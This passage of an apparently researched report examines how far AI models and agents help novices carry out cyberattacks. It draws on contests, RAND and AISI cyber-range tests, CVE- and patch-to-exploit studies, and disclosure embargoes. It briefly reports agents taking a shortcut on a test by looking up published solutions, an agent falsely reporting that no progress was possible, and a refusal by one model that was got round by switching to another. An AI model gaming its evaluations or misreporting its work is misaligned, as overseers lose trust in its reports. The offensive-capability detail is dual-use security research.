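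The contest studied by Tang and colleagues gives some support to both hypotheses. Among players who had little security knowledge but were used to working with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. The highest scorers generally had both kinds of experience. The two groups behind these percentages had only about 11 and 13 people.

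Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (2026) covers a much larger contest, comparing 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges in November 2025. The AI teams' advantage in speed was greatest among elite teams, but their advantage in challenges solved was greatest when the comparison included weaker teams. IT Brief New Zealand's headline about the report, *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, does not reflect the second result.

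| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Neither column settles the question. Hack The Box grouped teams by their final ranking, which depends on how many challenges they solved. The best teams solved most of the 36, so a threefold advantage was impossible among them. The 3.2 figure averages the ratios for individual challenges, so a challenge that almost nobody solved without AI can raise it considerably. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of only 1.7.

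The reported speeds are also inconsistent. Hack The Box's briefing reports that, among all teams that solved something, the AI teams were 43% faster by median time. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops. As with the finishing times in the RAND trial, some of that slowness could come from weak teams that would have given up without AI.

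Teams in the Hack The Box contest chose whether to use AI. Those that did had to connect an agent to the contest's systems, which probably discouraged casual entrants. More than half the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams, but many of those human-only teams may have lost interest. Hack The Box also sells security training, and its report recommends more training in both security and AI. The contest is therefore weak evidence about how much AI helps any given team, despite its size.

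Even with perfect data, whether AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts would depend on how researchers measured it. Suppose AI raises a beginner's success rate from 10% to 30% and an expert's from 50% to 80%. The gap narrows in relative terms, because the beginner's rate triples while the expert's rises by 60%, but it widens from 40 to 50 percentage points.

The evidence for levelling is somewhat stronger, because Basque and colleagues assigned AI help at random and compared novices with experts directly. The evidence for amplification comes mostly from comparing people who also differed in other ways. Amplification is still plausible for harder tasks, and the type of task probably explains much of the disagreement.

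### Which tasks favour beginners

AI tends to close the gap with experts on well-documented problems, because an expert would recognise the standard solution anyway. In the reverse-engineering experiment, AI correctly named 85% of the functions (self-contained sections of a program) that implemented well-known algorithms, while people named 66%. On the other functions, AI was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Macaulay and colleagues similarly found that, in contests up to mid-2026, models reliably solved challenges that resembled published ones but had more trouble with unusual application logic or new mathematics.

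Long tasks favour people who can judge which direction is worth pursuing. Basque and colleagues found that the best performers used AI less on large functions than the worst performers did, and tended to ask all their questions when they first looked at a function instead of returning to the AI repeatedly. In Hack The Box's contest, the AI teams' advantage peaked on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.9 times the human-only solve rate, and fell to 3.0 times on hard ones.

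It also matters whether the task shows when an answer is wrong. A contest website immediately rejects an incorrect solution, so a beginner can keep trying without understanding why the last attempt failed. There is no such check when an AI model describes a flaw that doesn't exist. Macaulay and colleagues describe an exercise in reconstructing a ship's route in which an assistant gave a confident but impossible answer, and the player discovered the error only by checking the coordinates by hand. Real attacks fall in between, since a failed login is obvious but each failure may alert a defender.

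These limits change as models improve. An autonomous agent using one of the same Claude models would have finished second in the contest that Tang and colleagues studied, so most players achieved much less with the assistant than the model could. The agent could also run commands itself, which may explain part of the gap. Human direction still helped on a longer task. When Yu and colleagues ran their agent once without a person, it never reached the internal network, although most of the people using it did.

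### Skill learned or borrowed

None of these studies tested what people could do afterwards without the AI. Tompkins and colleagues measured completed challenges rather than learning. The student in Schachner and Wachter's study said that by the end they could do beginner-level tasks alone but would probably still need help with advanced ones.

Experiments in other subjects suggest that much of the improvement can disappear. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which AI hints helped beginning programmers debug, but the advantage vanished when the hints stopped. Tompkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did worse on later unassisted exams than students who never had access. An AI tutor designed to withhold answers can reduce this harm, but an attacker has no reason to choose one.

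How people use AI's help may also affect how much they learn. In the reverse-engineering experiment, participants who named more parts of a program themselves understood it better, but AI-supplied names showed no such relationship. One of the most useful habits was to read an AI summary and then choose a name by hand. This doesn't prove that naming helps, since people who understand a program will name more of it, but naming a piece of code requires deciding what it does, which is much of the work of reverse engineering. One contest player told Macaulay and colleagues that he had meant to learn cryptography but never did after finding that the model could do it all.

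A criminal doesn't need to pass an exam, so relying on AI without learning the skill may be enough as long as the AI is available and its answers are right. But the provider can refuse a request or close an account. In Tang and colleagues' contest, 91% of the errors caused by guardrails occurred in the conversations of people with little AI experience. After a refusal, someone who hasn't learned the material has to find another model, because they can't go back to the manuals as a trained person could.

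## The same attack tasks given to AI agents

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up to its chatbot trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to an AI agent instead of human participants, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including the harder attack chains, which almost nobody in the trial had finished with or without a chatbot. The full set of challenges cost less than $20 to run. The researchers wrote plain prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise stepped in only when a process hung.

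### From explaining to doing

A chatbot user has to run each command and decide what to report back. If they paste the wrong line, the next piece of advice will address the wrong problem. An agent runs the command, reads the error and tries something else, so a beginner doesn't have to choose a tool, open it or read an explanation.

Automatic retries can greatly increase the chance that an attack chain succeeds. In the earlier example of five steps with a 50% chance each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. With up to three attempts per step, each step succeeds 87.5% of the time and the whole attack about 51%. A person with a chatbot can retry too, but each retry takes effort, and many beginners would give up.

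The beginner still has to install the agent. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people may find this daunting, but point out that a chatbot can help with it.

### A newer model or a better way to use it

The later RAND study used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. RAND's results don't cover older models as agents or newer models as chatbots, so they can't show how much each change contributed. Guardrails may also have affected the results, since half of the AI users in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues had requests refused, while Claude Code finished every task.

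Other tests suggest that the model matters a great deal. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran two Claude models in the same agent software against a practice network of 15 machines containing 27 hidden texts. Opus 4.6 found 14 of the texts in about eight hours, while the best run by the older Opus 4.5 found eight. Lost connections and similar faults ended eight of Opus 4.5's ten runs almost at once, so the comparison rests on very few attempts. The researchers call the model the dominant factor, but they compared single agents with groups of agents, not agents with chatbots.

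The software around the model can matter just as much. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind the leader, Anthropic's Mythos. Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen connected it to an attack "harness", software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task.

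The student contest described earlier comes closest to comparing an agent with a chatbot. The agent that would have finished second ran on a Claude model that the players also had as an assistant, so its advantage came from being able to take actions itself, from working without a student, or from both.

The two causes probably also strengthen each other. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose "log-linearly" with computing budget, meaning that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no plateau. AISI's later tests found that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. An agent can use a large budget unattended, whereas a chatbot has to wait for someone to read its replies, type and paste.

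### Could a novice do the same?

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to assume unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They argue that script kiddies no longer need someone more skilled to prepare their code, because Claude Code can write and run it for them. If real novices did as well as the researchers, AI would raise the success rate on the harder chains by close to 100 percentage points, because almost nobody completed them without it.

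No novices took part in the retest. The plain prompts are good evidence that the agent didn't need expert instructions, and a beginner could probably have written similar ones. But the researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a hung process. A novice might think a stalled agent was still working, or believe its report that nothing more could be done, as one experienced participant did in the penetration-testing experiment.

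Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money. At least some of the reported times and costs are therefore probably lower than they would have been on an untouched system. This could also happen outside a test if a company only partly repairs a system after a break-in and another attacker's agent finds what the first one left. Agents take other shortcuts too. In the 15-machine test, a team of Opus 4.6 agents appeared to find 19 hidden texts, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues threw out five because the agents had looked up published solutions.

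The biggest difference from a real attack is that nobody was defending the targets, as in the human trial. This is unrealistic for a bank, but less so for a small firm's forgotten server, which may also be unpatched and unmonitored. The RAND conclusion is plausible for such neglected systems, and a criminal case gives it some support. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that an amateur breached 14 companies with agents doing most of the work. The retest provides little evidence about systems that somebody maintains and monitors.

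### AISI's simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network built for practice attacks, usually much larger than a single capture-the-flag challenge. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from looking around a company network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

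In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, became the first model to finish this range. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Opus 4.6 had solved all of RAND's challenges, so a model could succeed on those and still be unable to take over a whole network, even an undefended one.

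That limit did not last long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier version had failed to complete. In December, AISI published results for Zero Energy, the hardened network mentioned earlier, which took five months to design, build and secure.

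| Published (2026) | Model | Range | Full completions | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | None |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | 0 | Automated only |
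| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | Automated only |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Automated only |

None of the ranges in the table had active defenders, meaning people or AI agents who investigate alerts and respond to an intruder. Zero Energy came closest, with endpoint protection (software on each machine that automatically blocks suspicious activity), but Zorz reports that it had no security team or incident response.

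The attacks on Zero Energy were still cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Besides running known tools, the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

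Some features of Zero Energy made it easier than intended. A misconfigured router let a model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users. But a real network may have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as outdated systems.

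AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also disabled the models' guardrails against cyberattacks, according to its December 2026 post on Zero Energy, so the results do not reflect what a member of the public would get.

Guardrails offer less protection on models that people can download, because users can remove them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) covers a Chinese model that has been downloadable since November. On three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. AISI says the ranges have stronger security measures, though those may not include anyone who responds to an attack. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at cyberattacks, and it thinks this gap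 has broadly held.

### When someone defends the network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested active defence by running Opus 4.6 against the same networks with and without AI defenders. On a network of six machines, the attacker captured all six hidden texts without defenders. With a defender on one web server, the attacker still captured four by getting in through a second server with the same flaw. It captured none when defenders covered every machine. On a network of 30 machines, it captured 20 texts without defenders, 18 to 21 with one machine defended, and none with every machine defended.

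The defenders had advantages that few companies could give them. They had administrator access to the machines they protected, and the attacker had only an hour. On the larger network, the defenders won by blocking traffic so thoroughly that every server became unreachable, which at a company would also shut out customers and staff.

Results were mixed on more elaborate networks built for military and corporate training exercises. The defender started 30 minutes early and knew the layout. In one scenario, the attacker compromised all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In the other, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its speed. Alias Robotics, the company behind much of the research, makes one of the defending models, so it has an interest in showing that AI defence works. Even so, the results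 suggest that an agent's success on an undefended range can greatly overstate what it would achieve against a competent defender.

A defender also makes retries risky. In the five-step example above, three attempts per step gave a 51% chance of success. If a defender notices half of the failed attempts and ends the attack as soon as they notice one, the chance falls to about 12%. If they notice only one in ten, it falls to about 39%. AISI's early ranges did not penalize models for setting off alerts.

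### What the attacker still has to supply

In all of these tests, researchers chose the target and the goal. A criminal has to find a victim with a usable flaw and something worth stealing. An agent could run software that scans the internet for exposed machines, but deciding which victim is likely to pay takes knowledge of businesses and crime.

Avoiding detection is already partly automated. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), a set of tests, found that agents could alter malicious code to get past a machine's defences. The agents still left warning signs, struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in, and varied widely between runs. Later models are better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once, in areas that included evasion. That is a generous standard for evasion, since one failure may expose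 an intruder. On longer scenarios that require a complete attack, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Skilled attackers may also get more from the same model. In its records of misuse, Anthropic found that higher-risk attackers differed from others in the systems they built around the model. These systems linked the stages of an attack and needed very little human input. A novice can use a ready-made agent instead, but may not know how to adapt it when it falls short.

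None of these tests included making money from an attack. They end when the agent finds the hidden text or gains control of the network. A thief with a stolen customer database still has to sell it or extort the company, and then collect the payment without being traced. Someone who can't do that may earn nothing, but can still do a lot of damage by deleting or publishing the data.

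## From a published advisory to a working attack

The agents in RAND's retest attacked systems that researchers had prepared for them. An attacker outside the laboratory often starts with an advisory or a CVE entry, which may contain little more than a product name, the affected versions and a sentence or two about the flaw. The attacker still has to work out where the flaw is, how to trigger it and what to do with it. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much of this work an AI agent can do from these short public descriptions.

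### The Illinois experiment

Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign ran the first test to attract wide attention, published as *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered 15 real flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications, and installed the vulnerable versions in a sealed-off environment. Their agent used only 91 lines of code to connect OpenAI's GPT-4 to a web browser, a search engine and a terminal. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given their CVE descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

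The 87% is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five attempts. Individual attempts succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, so the average cost per success was about $8.80.

The model, tools and flaws were the same in both conditions, so the 80-point gap measures how much the description helped the agent, including by helping it find things online. This is not uplift as defined earlier, because the public material changed while the AI stayed the same. The result therefore doesn't show how much the agent would help a person.

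The description seems to have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaw as well as find it. Without it, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. It also tended to pick one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider others, so part of the gap is due to the agent's very simple design. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, reproduces the abstract of the group's next paper, in which a team of agents exploited some real flaws without a description.

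Fifteen cases are enough to show that the description made a large difference to this agent. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, running from about 60% to 98% with the description and from almost zero to about 32% without it. But the 87% success rate can't be generalised to all published flaws, because Fang and colleagues left out closed-source software and any flaw they could not reproduce, sometimes because its CVE description was too vague. The sample therefore favoured flaws with useful descriptions.

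### Exploits that were already online

The security researcher Chris Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws (*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). The agent could search the web, so it might have found these exploits and run them. Fang and colleagues do not appear to have replied in public. They had reported in their paper that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that the agent exploited nine of those. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised how to exploit them, but it could still have looked this up online.

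Finding public exploits through search can't explain every success. The agent failed on only two flaws, so it must have exploited at least two of the four for which Rohlf found no public exploit. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, had the same search tool and exploited none of the flaws, which suggests that being able to search for exploits was not enough. Fang and colleagues thought these models were much worse at using tools.

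Rohlf's objection is a serious challenge to the idea that GPT-4 could analyse an unfamiliar flaw, but it matters less to how much skill an attacker needs. A script kiddie can use a public exploit that runs as supplied, but even Dang and colleagues' trained participants at first couldn't get most published demonstrations to work. An agent that finds, repairs and runs a demonstration removes much of that difficulty, even if it discovers nothing new.

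The experiment is also weak evidence about what a beginner could have done in 2024. Its prompt was long and detailed, and the researchers withheld it from the published paper at OpenAI's request. In an interview with Gregory (2024), Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology wondered whether the agent had worked without human help. Yang considered language models closer to a co-pilot or a training tool, since a person still had to give them instructions and options.

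### Larger tests

Later tests with more flaws found smaller effects. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on 40 flaws in web applications. The best agents exploited 13% of the flaws when they weren't given a description and 25% when they were.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 memory-safety flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, an AI agent received the program's source code, typically about 390,000 lines, and a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. It had to produce an input that crashed the unpatched version of the program but not the patched one. GPT-4.1 did this for 3.5% of the flaws without the description and about 9.4% with it.

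| Test | Flaws | Model | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15 | GPT-4 | 7% | 87% |
| *CVE-Bench* | 40 | GPT-4o | 13% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,507 | GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 9.4% |

The tasks differ too much to compare the success rates directly, but the description helped in all three. It multiplied the number of successes by 13 in the Illinois experiment, by about two in *CVE-Bench* and by nearly three in CyberGym. Real advisories may help less than CyberGym's descriptions, because Wang and colleagues excluded flaws whose original text did not give an approximate location and cause.

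The highest success rate they reported was 22%, from GPT-5 in 2025 on a sample of 300 flaws. Models have since improved a great deal at related tasks. By November 2026, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) could describe a recommended set of ten CyberGym flaws as a mix of ones that leading agents usually solve and ones they rarely solve.

An agent does better when it can use everything a CVE entry links to. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating agents that collects the description, the advisory, the code fix and any public demonstration. It then installs the vulnerable software, writes an exploit and checks that the exploit works. The system reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. If that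 average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40.

Human labour costs far more. Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert would need half an hour per flaw, which would cost $25 at $50 an hour. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about five hours, or $250 at the same rate. Researchers now set small budgets for their agents. *NICE*, for example, limits its agents to $2 and 90 minutes for each CVE number.

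To see how much each source of information contributed, Ullah and colleagues withheld some of it for 15 flaws that their system could reliably reproduce with complete information. The system still reproduced 11 without the advisory or a demonstration, 10 without the code fix, and 9 from the CVE description alone. The rate for published flaws in general would be lower, because these were easy cases. In a separate case study, the system used a one-sentence description to reproduce a flaw that let someone crash a Python library. It succeeded on its second run, after 20 minutes and $4.50 in total.

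Their figures on public demonstrations are harder to interpret because they conflict. They report that 231 of the 428 reproduced flaws had no public demonstration, which would mean that the system did better without one. But in their breakdown of the 25 most common types of flaw, the success rate was 56% with a demonstration and 43% without one. The breakdown is more plausible, and even on its figures, the system succeeded on roughly four in ten flaws that had no public demonstration to copy.

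A novice could not have got these results in 2025 by pasting a CVE entry into an ordinary model. When Ullah and colleagues replaced their multi-agent system with a single agent running OpenAI's o3, the single agent reproduced none of the 15 easy flaws. But they published their system's code, so other people can use it without designing it themselves, much as they can use Metasploit without writing exploits.

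Installing the vulnerable software was a common obstacle. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 web flaws and found that they handled flaws in simple libraries well. The agents consistently failed on services that needed several components and a login, and did badly when information was missing. Ullah and colleagues found a similar pattern, with success rates of 73% for flaws in libraries and 18% for flaws in desktop applications. An attacker can sometimes skip the installation because the victim is already running the software, but then has to experiment on a live system, where a failed attempt may raise an alarm.

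Reproducing a flaw isn't a complete attack either, because crashing a program doesn't give the attacker control of the machine. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests the remaining step separately, using 898 cases based on real flaws. In each case, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack.

### A flaw found from a hint

In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described how little an agent had needed to know about a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw could let a visitor reach files outside the folder that the server was meant to share. Someone had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable and reported it privately (Madhavapeddy, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*).

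Before studying the flaw in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his agent to look for similar problems in the affected code. Claude Fable refused, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro complied and found several related flaws. His agent then produced a working exploit against his own test server in under a minute, before any public fix existed.

He then publicly posted a proposed fix so other developers could review it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for security fixes.

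The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the post "somewhat alarming", and Schneier (2026) shared it in September in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. Neither reports an independent test, so this remains one expert's account of one flaw. Madhavapeddy knew which part of the code to examine and what type of mistake to look for, which is much more than most rumours reveal. A useful control would be to give the agent the same code with no hint, or with a false one, since it might have found something anyway. The requests to his website are also ambiguous, because scanners have long tried this type of attack on web servers everywhere.

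Still, his account is consistent with the larger tests. CyberGym's descriptions, only a sentence or two long, nearly tripled the success rate of a much weaker model. A novice who overheard the same hint could have repeated it to an agent, but might not have known whether the result was real.

### What this does to embargoes

Under an embargo, the people who know about a flaw keep it secret until a fix is ready. The finder reports it privately, and the maintainers write and test a fix and may warn companies that distribute the software so that everyone can release the fix on the same day. This protects users if nobody else finds the flaw first and any leak is too vague to help an attacker.

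AI weakens both conditions. When one person finds a flaw with a widely available model, others can find it the same way. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, ROI AI (2026) quotes two other participants in a security mailing list discussion. Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily discover any flaw found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree. ROI AI considered duplicate reports useful because they help maintainers decide what to fix first.

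Vague leaks are the second problem. In a follow-up to the OCaml post, Madhavapeddy (2026) argued that the fix now matters less than the knowledge that a flaw exists. Some embargoes deliberately leave part of the evidence in public. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes how a Linux developer posted a fix openly, as is normal for Linux networking code, but told only a closed list of engineers how serious the flaw was. An outsider noticed the change, understood its importance and published it. People could do this before AI, but it took time and expertise.

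If agents work much better with a hint, keeping the hint secret is more valuable than it used to be. Long embargoes with many participants suffer most, because they give a hint more chances to leak. Suppose 30 people know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance per week of letting a usable hint slip. The chance of at least one leak is about 26% over one week and 70% over four. As models improve at finding flaws without a hint, even a perfectly kept secret will protect users for less time.

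Maintainers would therefore benefit from shorter embargoes, but the number of reports makes them harder to achieve. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-transfer program rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through the code-hosting site GitHub in its first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. The wait for a CVE number from GitHub had also grown from two or three days to three or four weeks, so Craig-Wood was releasing fixes without one.

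InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's main recommendation as faster patching and releases. Google can send small updates straight to Chrome users, but the maintainers of a library like cohttp can't, because other developers build the library into their own programs.

### How much an advisory should reveal

Once a fix is out, administrators need an advisory that helps them decide how soon to install it. An administrator with 30 updates waiting and time to install five this week needs to know which versions are affected, whether an attacker must log in first, which settings expose the flaw and what an attacker could do with it. An advisory that only recommends updating "as soon as possible" gives no reason to install that update before the others.

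The details in an advisory that help defenders also help attackers. When Ullah and colleagues withheld advisories from their system, most of the new failures came from setting up the software and checking the result, not from writing the exploit. The missing information included the versions of supporting software and the conditions under which the flaw appears, which administrators also need to tell whether a system is exposed. An advisory's writer can leave out demonstration code and the exact location of the flaw, but can't remove everything useful to attackers without making the advisory much less useful to defenders.

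Leaving out detail slows some attackers down. With only the CVE description, Ullah and colleagues' system failed on six of the 15 flaws it could otherwise reproduce. It needed only some extra time and money to reproduce the other nine, and a better model would probably solve some of the six it missed. Withholding detail also achieves less when the code fix is public, since an agent can study the fix instead.

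Attackers may not wait for a public proof of concept. Madhavapeddy cites a 2026 flaw in marimo, a Python programming tool. The first recorded attack attempt came nine hours after the advisory, when no proof of concept was public. This doesn't show that the attacker used AI, but an administrator who checks advisories once a week would probably not have seen this one in time.

One compromise is to publish the affected versions and the urgency first, and the technical explanation some days later. This works best for software that updates itself, because most users have the fix before the explanation appears. With a library, attackers can learn which code to examine from the first notice alone and start at once, while the people at risk may have to wait for the makers of their programs to release updates too.

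## From a security patch to a working exploit

A patch usually reveals more about a flaw than the advisory does, because it contains the repair. For years, few people could work backwards from the repair to an exploit, which gave users time to install the update. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview could produce exploits from some Firefox and Windows patches within hours.

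### Why patch diffing needed experts

Patch diffing is easier with open-source software because developers publish every change to the source code. The analyst still has to understand why the old code was unsafe and what input would trigger the flaw.

Microsoft distributes Windows as compiled programs, which lack most of the names and structure that make source code readable. An analyst has to use a decompiler to reconstruct approximate source code. *Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025), a post for the security company Akamai, describes the rest of the work. The analyst guesses which file contains the flaw, compares its old and new versions, separates the security fix from routine changes, works out the cause, and traces how an attacker could reach the faulty code. This can take weeks. One Windows update in May 2025 changed 3,791 functions in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

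Turning the flaw into an exploit takes further skill, because modern systems have protections that defeat simple attacks on memory. Despite early automation by Brumley and colleagues, writing exploits generally remained specialist work.

*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study, gives examples of how long exploits have taken to follow a patch. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear. The study also cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit.

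These delays are only a rough guide to how long patch diffing took. WannaCry's makers used a stolen US National Security Agency exploit that hackers had published a month after the patch. Citrix Bleed is a better example because researchers built the public exploit by comparing the patched and unpatched versions, but some attackers were already using the flaw before the fix.

### Models as assistants to analysts

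In 2025, AI models could already help with the search for the faulty code. *Vulnerability Discovery with LLM-Powered Patch Diffing*, by the security firm Bishop Fox, describes tests on four critical flaws in closed-source products. Ordinary software decompiled the old and new versions and picked out the functions that had changed. One of three Claude models summarised each change, then ranked the functions by how well they matched the maker's advisory, so that an analyst could start with the best matches.

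In about two-thirds of the tests, a function known to be vulnerable ranked in the top 25. Almost any ranking would meet that standard for one of the flaws, because its patch changed only 27 functions and two of them were vulnerable. The most impressive result came from a patch that changed 1,424 functions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 put a vulnerable one in the top five in all ten runs, each of which cost about $35 and took about 42 minutes. A random ranking would put one there less than 1% of the time.

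The newer Claude Sonnet 4 never succeeded on that patch, but Bishop Fox's *LLM-Assisted Vulnerability Research*, a longer guide to the same tests, attributes this to Amazon's service limiting the firm's use of the model. The fourth flaw had a very short advisory, and most of the 708 changes were routine protections unrelated to the flaw. Every model failed until the researchers told them to ignore those protections, and then only the smallest, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded. A novice probably wouldn't have known to give that instruction.

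Dahan's system, PatchDiff-AI, automated more of the work. It used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to find the right file, identify the faulty function and explain the cause. Akamai checked only selected reports. In those, the system found the function 83.9% of the time and the correct cause 71.4% of the time, but its success rate across all reports is uncertain. The average report cost about 14 cents.

An explanation of a flaw still has to be turned into a working exploit. Dahan used one report to crash Windows within a few hours, but also investigated the wrong kind of file because of a false statement from the model. Dahan concluded that the model did most of the work but needed "close supervision from an experienced researcher", so AI at this stage made experts faster but did not replace them.

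### Anthropic's test on Firefox

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model could turn a patch into an exploit without supervision. They began with 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Attackers who target a browser often start with that part.

For each fix, the model received the public code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after the fix, which included a tool that detects memory errors. The researchers withheld the advisory, the original finder's demonstration, the private bug report, and a test that Mozilla's developers had published with the fix. The model could run commands and edit files but had no internet access, so it couldn't look up an existing exploit, as GPT-4 might have done in the Illinois experiment.

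A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old version but not the patched one, which made it unlikely that the model had found some other flaw. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code should not be able to reach, again only on the old version. Reading the secret showed that the model's code had escaped the engine's restrictions.

Each model had three attempts per fix. Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 fixes, compared with 11 for Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, and two for the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview finished its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. In a separate test with 50 attempts per fix, it succeeded every time on seven of the fixes, and Opus 4.8 did so on one.

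Mythos Preview turned eight of its proofs of concept into exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.8. The first exploit took just under an hour, including the proof of concept, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had published the fix for the bug behind that first exploit in its source code 18 days before it released the corrected version of Firefox. Someone with the model could therefore have had an exploit before ordinary users could install the fix.

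### Windows patches without source code

Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel that Microsoft fixed in January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. All were privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it.

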